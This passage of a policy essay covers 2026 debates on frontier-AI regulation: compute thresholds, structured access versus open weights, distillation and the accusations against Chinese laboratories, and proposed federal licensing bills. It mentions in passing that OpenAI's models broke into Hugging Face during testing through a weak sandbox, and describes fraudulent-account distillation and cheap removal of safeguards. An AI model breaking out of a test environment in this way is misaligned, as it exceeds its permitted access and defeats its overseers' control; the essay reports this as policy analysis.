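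Sacks has a better point about start-ups. At the prices used above for S.B. 1047, 10^25 operations cost about $11 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more start-ups will be able to as chips get cheaper.

But Anthropic's proposal, as McCandlish describes it, is for large developers. If California lowered its line to 10^25 and kept the $500 million revenue test, a start-up above the line would have only the lighter duties and would not have to give the state a safety framework. A start-up also would not normally be covered just for fine-tuning somebody else's large model, because S.B. 53's line applies to the computation the company itself used. Whether the federal bill would treat start-ups the same way depends on how it defines a large developer.

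Sacks's wish to regulate only true frontier companies is an argument for a good company-size test. A higher compute line would exempt small developers, but it would also exempt models from efficient large developers, as has happened with most of Anthropic's models in California. On the evidence so far, a 10^25 line with a revenue test identifies the leading developers' models better than a 10^26 line does.

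At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, the lower line could miss as much by 2030 as the present one does now. Lowering the line also would not have made the July break-in clearly reportable, because S.B. 53's definition of an incident would still have required injury, catastrophic harm or proof of deception.

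## Controlled access, open weights and distillation

Thresholds help a government decide which models to watch. A developer can also try to prevent harm directly, by controlling who uses a model and what they do with it. Such controls don't depend on how much computation went into training, but they only work if people who would misuse the model can't get the same abilities elsewhere.

### GPT-2's staged release

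In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It published only the smallest at first, because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three in order of size, in May, August and November.

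OpenAI spent the nine months looking for misuse and reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company watched public forums where people organise disinformation and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who lacked the skill to do it. It found no large-scale misuse, though it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

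Outside partners studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell showed people hand-picked fake news stories, and readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions both scored around 75%, close to real New York Times articles, so on this measure the last delay, before the largest version was released, achieved little. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy.

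Meanwhile, students replicated GPT-2. One in Munich decided not to publish his version, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding the weights would no longer stop anyone determined. The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have helped prevent it or GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals.

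### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should focus on how people should be able to use a model rather than on which files to publish. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was not an example of this approach, because the company had no control over a version after publishing it.

He thought partial publication could not separate good uses from bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive replies, once published a chatbot without the code that makes it produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

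Under structured access, the developer keeps the model's weights and training code to itself, and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other programs use the model. Rules on use determine who can use the model and for what. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. OpenAI could also monitor requests, block users and change the rules later. Other controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards or building their own copy.

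Controlled access works well against misuse that shows up in the requests or the user's identity, such as bulk spam. It works less well when a harmless user and a dangerous one ask the same thing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases in which researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly with the stated aim of finding medicines. The company's biology filter let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep known weapons away from novices, and a filter cannot detect a user's intent. The company concluded that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

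Structured access assumes that the weights of the model, and of any equally capable model, stay private. It also assumes that users can't copy a model's abilities by using it. Shevlane saw a risk to the second assumption, since a user might train a new model on the old one's answers, and he suggested limiting how many requests each user could make.

### Leaked and published weights

The first assumption began to fail within months. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan for anyone to download.

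Meta had handed out the LLaMA files themselves, so the leak confirms Shevlane's warning that recipients pass information on. Companies then weakened his scheme more by publishing strong models on purpose. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba followed with their own models. OpenAI can guard its weights perfectly and still prevent very little misuse if someone else gives away an equally good model.

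Structured access therefore still offers protection for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Barry used a similar method for cyber ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own estimate of the cyber lag in the summer of 2026.

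| Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, American open models only, same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability, summer 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |

In general ability, the lag between open-weight models and the best released closed models shows no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95. In cyber ability, the lag has shrunk from between six and ten months to about four, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. All these figures leave out closed models that companies have not released, so the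 lag behind the best existing model is longer.

What people can do with open models can also change greatly while the models' lag behind the best ones stays constant. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, while Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. A criminal with a model four months behind the best was not very dangerous in 2024, but by late 2026 a model with the same lag was a capable hacking tool.

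### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open models. They found that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so a government could not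 find this use by looking at spending or stop it by acting against a supplier.

The chairmen compare the trend with Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is a little strained, because Huawei's customers depended on it for parts and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

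The chairmen's argument about misuse is stronger. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of computation. They also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks this autumn used a DeepSeek model. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want American developers to offer an alternative. An American open model would deal with dependence on China, but someone could strip its safeguards just as cheaply.

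### The case for open weights

People who build on open weights often want things that no rented service offers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Other users keep sensitive data on their own machines. A published model also can't be taken away, whereas foreign customers of Mythos and Fable could lose access when the United States put export controls on those models in June.

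Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during July's break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. One critic, Papadatos, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

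Another argument against controlled access is that it gives a few companies a great deal of influence by letting them decide who may use the best models, a decision in which they have a commercial interest. Shevlane replied that governments could set the rules for access. He added that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it, but no say in how anyone else does. The reply is reasonable in principle, but it depends on a government being willing to write such rules, and for most of the period since 2022 companies have written their own.

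Governments have mostly accepted the case for openness. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free, open models from some paperwork unless the model is in the top tier. In July 2024, an agency of the US Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights, citing a lack of evidence, and proposed watching for risks instead. Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it, as Mozilla notes. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

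The benefits Mozilla describes come almost entirely from models that don't help hackers or weapons makers. These benefits are a good reason not to restrict open weights in general, but a much weaker reason to publish a model that can hack into a bank.

### How distillation works

The second assumption, that using a model doesn't hand over its abilities, fails through distillation. In its original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a large "teacher" model trains a small "student" with soft labels. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

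p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of word i, p_i is its probability, and T, the temperature, controls how evenly the model spreads the probability. Suppose the text is "She poured milk into her" and the scores for "coffee", "tea" and "soup" are 6, 3 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%. At T = 3 they are 64%, 24% and 12%.

An ordinary training text shows only that the next word was "coffee", while the teacher model's probabilities also show that "tea" would have been plausible and "soup" less so. The developer trains the student model to minimise −Σ p_i log q_i, where p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each word. The student therefore learns more from each example than it would from the text alone.

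People who use a model through a service usually see only the text it produces, but that text turned out to be enough to train another model to behave similarly. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with one of OpenAI's models, then less than $100 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model in a small blind comparison.

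Reasoning models made text much more valuable, because they write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek published the best-known example with R1 in January 2025:

1. It collected questions, many with answers that a program could check.
2. It had its large model write out full solutions.
3. It threw away wrong or unreadable ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and added about 200,000 on other subjects.
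4. It fine-tuned six smaller open models to reproduce these texts token by token.

The students needed no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek reported these scores:

| Model | American school mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
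| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The last row shows that when DeepSeek gave the same 32-billion-parameter model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it ended up well behind the version trained only to copy R1's solutions.

Far fewer examples can help. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip per hour. The model's score on the same contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, though these figures are noisy because the contest has only 30 questions. The thousand examples probably drew out mathematics from the model's pretraining more than they taught it anything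 new.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of taking another 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September its list had grown to seven companies, and for five of them it gave new counts:

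| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept copies for training. SenseTime bought conversations from resellers who had recorded them. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that such purchases are especially hard to stop because the buyer never contacts the model.

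American security agencies backed the accusations the same month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and call distillation the core of those companies' development. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. China warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to hold back its models.

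Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but it comes from the company's own logs, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked an account to a particular laboratory. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Its counts measure traffic rather than training data, since Zhipu used many of the exchanges to clean up text it already had.

The agencies' advisory is more obviously flawed, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1. The list may refer to later updates of the two models, but distilling GPT-5 can't explain the original R1. DeepSeek had also shown with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning alone could teach its model to reason. Large-scale distillation very probably happened, but it's unclear how much of Chinese progress it explains, and "core" seems too strong a word for its role in the early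 DeepSeek models.

### Quotas, thresholds and New York's clause

Shevlane's limit on requests was a sensible precaution for 2022, but it does little against these methods. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A busy programming assistant can easily send that many. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. Any quota low enough to block that would also block ordinary customers, and a project the size of *s1* could be run from a single account.

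Compute thresholds fare no better. Suppose DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the developer trained on each of them twice. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters would then take:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

At the chip prices used earlier for S.B. 1047, that costs about $1,700. Buying the answers from a closed model at $25 per million tokens would add $100,000. Alibaba's pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so a regulator who counts operations would see distillation raise the total by less than a two-thousandth. The EU treats a company that modifies a model as its provider once the modification uses a third of the original training compute, and distillation falls far below that.

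New York's legislators tried to deal with this in the RAISE bill, which they passed in June 2025. The bill covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's output, so it would have applied to training on reasoning traces.

The clause would have caught few of the cases that worry Anthropic. A fine-tuning run like the one above costs a tiny fraction of $5 million. The bill's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. And a company that uses false identities to collect its data is unlikely to tell New York where the data came from.

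The clause would have worked better on a large laboratory that distils its own biggest model into cheaper ones. The laboratory knows when it has done this and, because the practice is common and legitimate, has no reason to hide it. Now that the legislature has removed the clause, such a model is covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. If Anthropic distilled any of its sub-threshold Claude models from a larger one, the original bill might have covered them.

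### Limits of distilled models and free weights

Distilled models usually perform worse than their teachers, as every student in DeepSeek's table does. The gap can be wider than tests suggest. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that people rated models trained on ChatGPT's answers highly because the models had picked up its confident style, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that those answers barely covered. Training on reasoning traces transfers more than style, but it still depends on the student model having knowledge of the subject.

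Anthropic's own research was less reassuring. The company reports that distilling a frontier model's general reasoning helped the student model with dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the copied text contained little about them, but it gives no figures. The two findings are compatible if the student already has the knowledge and mainly lacks the ability to reason with it.

Distillation also requires an existing teacher model. DeepSeek thought that going beyond the current frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore reduces how far a developer lags behind the frontier, but does not put it ahead.

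Open or stolen weights matter less if a model needs vast amounts of inference to perform at its best, because whoever runs the model has to pay for that inference. Ord made this point in early 2025.

His condition hasn't been met so far, at least for most uses. The Decoder reports that open models that match older closed ones on cyber tasks are much cheaper to run. Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Inference costs limit how many copies an attacker can run at once, but they don't protect a target worth more than the attack costs.

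Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, so access can still be controlled there. A host can monitor requests and block users as a closed developer does, but a determined attacker can rent chips and run the model himself.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Restricted release returned because models developed strong cyber abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public and gave access only to those who met strict criteria, which is a form of structured access. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

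Controlled access now has a more modest purpose than it did in 2022. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. By that measure, restricting Mythos gave defenders about five months.

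Restricting access does seem to have protected Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, since Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil either. Zhipu did try to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, which is open to the public with strong safeguards, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its staff thought were less well guarded. This account comes from Anthropic, which built the safeguards, and according to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. But if Anthropic's account is right, a careful developer mainly diverts the copying to a less careful one.

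Five months help only if the fixes reach users in time. In research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can now use a published fix to find and exploit a weakness before the update reaches users.

Structured access is out of date as a way to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently, because other companies publish comparable weights within months, helped by distillation. It still delays the ability's spread and gives defenders access first.

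American policy in 2026 has concentrated on closed models. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of some of them for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web, it doesn't cover open models so far. A check before release would matter more for an equally capable open model, because its developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

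## Licences and approval before release

Structured access leaves the developer to decide who may use a model, but under a licensing regime no one may release a covered model, or in stricter versions even train one, without permission from a government agency. The agency can later withdraw that permission. This reverses the usual default, because a model stays unreleased until the agency acts, whereas in California a new model can go on sale without any action by officials.

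### Certification and an "FDA for algorithms"

Scherer's certification scheme, which he posted in 2015 and published in a law journal in 2016, was close to licensing, but certification was optional. Uncertified systems would be subject to strict liability, so their victims would not have to prove negligence, as victims of certified systems would. The agency would not need to search for uncertified systems, because injured people and their lawyers would find them. But a lawsuit deters only a company that can pay, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns.

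Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, and Tutt wanted a similar agency for the most complex and dangerous algorithms. A developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures were in place against harmful misuse.

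The first half of that standard has the same weakness as the EU's first draft. A trial can show that a pill lowers blood pressure because that is its purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The second half, about misuse, has held up better.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. He thought smaller companies and open-source projects should face a lighter burden.

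Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) set out the case in detail. It gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models spread quickly through theft or open release. It proposed that the government set safety standards, require developers to report what they were building, and enforce the standards. Licences were one way to enforce them, and the paper distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one, which would be more intrusive. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, as did Sara Hooker, who a year later wrote the critique of compute thresholds.

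In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing with Altman, published an outline for a law. An independent body would license developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release, control its training data and report incidents. The outline gave GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model but left the threshold to be set later. Read literally in 2026, it would require a licence for models that anyone can download for free.

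### What a licensing regime needs

An agency can't license anything until it knows which models need permission, what a model must do to pass, who will check, and roughly how many applications to expect.

Technical change has made the definition of covered models more outdated than any other part of these proposals. A bad definition also does more harm under a licensing law than under a reporting law. A company covered by mistake has to file some documents under a reporting law, but under a licensing law it can't sell its product. A dangerous model that falls outside the definition can be released without permission. Under a licensing threshold of 10^26 operations, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without applying for a licence.

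No agreed standard for passing existed in 2023, so there was none for new technology to make obsolete. The proposals left the future agency to set one, and that task has since become harder. Unlike an approved drug, which remains the same molecule, a model can improve after approval through longer reasoning, new tools or further fine-tuning. Whether or not the available tests are good enough, the agency would have to say exactly what it had approved.

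The number of staff an agency needs depends heavily on how many developers it covers and how often it must review their models. Suppose five developers each release a new model every two months and a review takes a month. The agency then has two or three reviews open at a time, which seems manageable. If every weekly update needed its own review, it would have about 22 open. If the definition instead covered forty developers, each still releasing a model every two months, it would have 20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint that OpenAI published that June, argues more generally that a requirement for approval before release is binding only to the extent that the agency has the people and tools to keep up.

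The agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A June 2026 draft bill would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). At the prices used earlier for S.B. 1047, a year's funding would be slightly less than the cost of one training run of 10^26 operations.

Only about five developers are still at the frontier, by the Institute for Security and Technology's count, but many more are close behind, including some in China and some that release their model weights publicly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in June 2023 that licensing was not feasible because training costs were falling and capable models would spread regardless. They were largely right about the spread. A US licensing agency can still control when an American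 company releases the world's best model, but open models lag by only a few months, and the agency can't keep a comparable model off the internet for much longer than that.

Withdrawing a licence is similarly limited, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies people have already downloaded of a model whose weights it has published. Legislators have been reluctant to require a way to shut down even hosted models. CSIS found that the shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of S.B. 1047 and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it.

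Licensing is therefore partly out of date. The usual trigger for requiring a licence no longer identifies the right models, and licensing can't permanently stop an ability from spreading. It can still delay a release by one of a few large companies while somebody examines the model.

### Did politics or technology defeat licensing?

Licensing may instead have failed for political reasons, and the dates mostly support this explanation. Congress had not created a licensing body by the time OpenAI released o1, sixteen months after Altman's testimony and a year after the Blumenthal–Hawley outline. Few politicians can have been thinking about inference scaling during that period. Biden's order of October 2023 asked developers for reports rather than licence applications, though a president would have needed Congress to set up a full licensing system anyway.

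Many people worried about capture, meaning that large companies might turn the rules to their own advantage. Getting a licence costs money, and OpenAI could afford lawyers and testers more easily than a start-up could. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a new agency, testified beside Altman and warned that heavy requirements could keep out small players while achieving little.

Supporters replied that a high threshold would exempt small firms, as Altman had suggested. That answers part of the objection, but only licensed companies could build the best models, which would be above the threshold, and a newcomer would have to pass a test that existing licence holders had helped to write.

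OpenAI's later behaviour is some evidence that it didn't want licences as a barrier to competitors. On 8 May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. If OpenAI had expected licences to protect it, it would have had little reason to change its position just as competition grew. But it may have decided that having no regulation was even better for it, so its 2023 proposal may still have been self-interested.

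Altman's second testimony came less than four months after DeepSeek released R1, and the hearing was about beating China. The new administration had the same priority. CSIS describes a consistent turn to deregulation from the start of President Trump's second term, including a July 2025 action plan that opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute to CAISI. The change of administration better explains why licensing stayed off the agenda in 2025 than why Congress did nothing in 2023 and 2024.

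The return of approval in 2026 is the best test of the two explanations. It came back because officials had become more afraid of the models, even though the technical problems had got worse since 2023. Compute thresholds worked less well, open models were much more useful to criminals, and developers had more ways to change a model after a check. If technical problems had ended licensing, they should also have prevented its return.

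Technical progress did affect the politics of approval, though. DeepSeek's progress made competition with China a more convincing argument against requiring it, and a year later Anthropic's Mythos model strengthened the argument that AI was dangerous enough to need it.

### How approval came back

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. CSIS records that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Like a licence, such an order would put the burden of proof on the developer. The June order dropped the compulsion and asked for voluntary access, but by then CAISI had testing agreements with the five companies most likely to need a licence: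 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

On 12 June, the administration issued an export control directive that cut off access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not an American citizen. It used a power meant for trade because there was no licensing law and it had no dedicated procedure for deciding whether a model was too dangerous.

Members of Congress were already working on a law. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They turned its core into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the seven weeks between draft and bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

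The July bill would have the government license inspectors, called "independent verification organisations", according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Each very large developer would have to hire one to assess its precautions continuously. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the bill, notes that such an order could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

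In exchange, FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators considered a similar exchange, which would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models.

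Three years after their licensing outline, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive.

### Three federal bills in December 2026

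By early December Trahan had revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte was not a formal sponsor of the revised version. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The table combines their comparison with the tiers and emergency order in the July version of FRONTIER.

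| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for larger companies | Advanced AI models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Checkpoint | Continuing assessment, no approval needed | Approval before release | Tests before internal use and before release |
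| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through approval | Yes |
| Power to block | Emergency order suspending a model | Regulator refuses approval | Commerce Secretary blocks release, with emergency orders from the start |

Only MONITOR is a full licensing law. This matters most when test results are unclear. Suppose that after a month nobody can say whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under MONITOR, the company has to wait for approval. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company can release the model, because the evaluator must refer it only after concluding that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Under SAFE, the company has to wait only if the government writes a standard that requires evidence of safety, rather than one that requires evidence of danger.

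SAFE's check comes earliest because it covers models that a company uses only internally. MONITOR's approval comes before release, so by itself it would have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing. A check before internal use might not have prevented it either, since the models were still being evaluated. But SAFE would also have put government evaluators inside the company, and they could have noticed a weak sandbox.

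Proposals choose who tests models partly to prevent capture by the companies being tested. Private evaluators depend on the companies that hire them, which is why FRONTIER would have the government license evaluators. Government testers don't depend on these companies for business, though they may hope to work for them later. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five leading laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than relying on a new private industry. This argument is weaker if a lower threshold means dozens of companies must be assessed.

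### Anthropic's standard for blocking a model

Anthropic's leaked draft, the bill with the 10^25 threshold, would have made blocking a model much harder. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and be paid by the companies they assessed. Like FRONTIER's evaluators, they would have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk. TechSpot reports that the Commerce Department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model threatened deaths or damage above California's thresholds, and that the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

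The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft could make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because it also stopped states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

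Bullock criticised the evaluators' independence. They could certify themselves, so he expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could update the rules. But he thought the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and containment failures.

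Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the court's role. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that a court could act quickly in an emergency, as courts do with dangerous workplaces. Cimino also said the draft left national security powers and export controls intact. This seems to conflict with TechSpot's account, in which no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

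Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison supports the other side. Under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, which stops the danger before the two sides argue the case. He wants a similar formal power to take an AI model down at once, with a quick challenge in court afterwards.

Both want a judge involved, but they disagree about whether the government or the developer should wait for the ruling. Anthropic had reason to fear an arbitrary order, since the government had restricted two of its models in June. But a developer that wins in court can put a hosted model back online, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen or published weights. For the rare dangers that the draft covered, an immediate order with a short deadline for review seems better. Officials could also use such orders to threaten companies, so the deadline would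 need to be strict.

### What the new versions changed

Under most of the 2023 proposals, a single agency would have assessed each model once, before release. The newer proposals add continuing assessment, and SAFE also adds checks before internal use. This approach suits current practice much better than a single assessment would, because developers now update models often and use them internally for long periods.

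Whether a rule applies now depends partly on the company, not just the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft behind FRONTIER covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. The July bill set duties by company size. This protects start-ups and reduces one worry about regulatory capture. The June draft also counted an event as a safety incident even if nobody had been hurt, which would have avoided one of the problems California's law had with the Hugging Face break-in.

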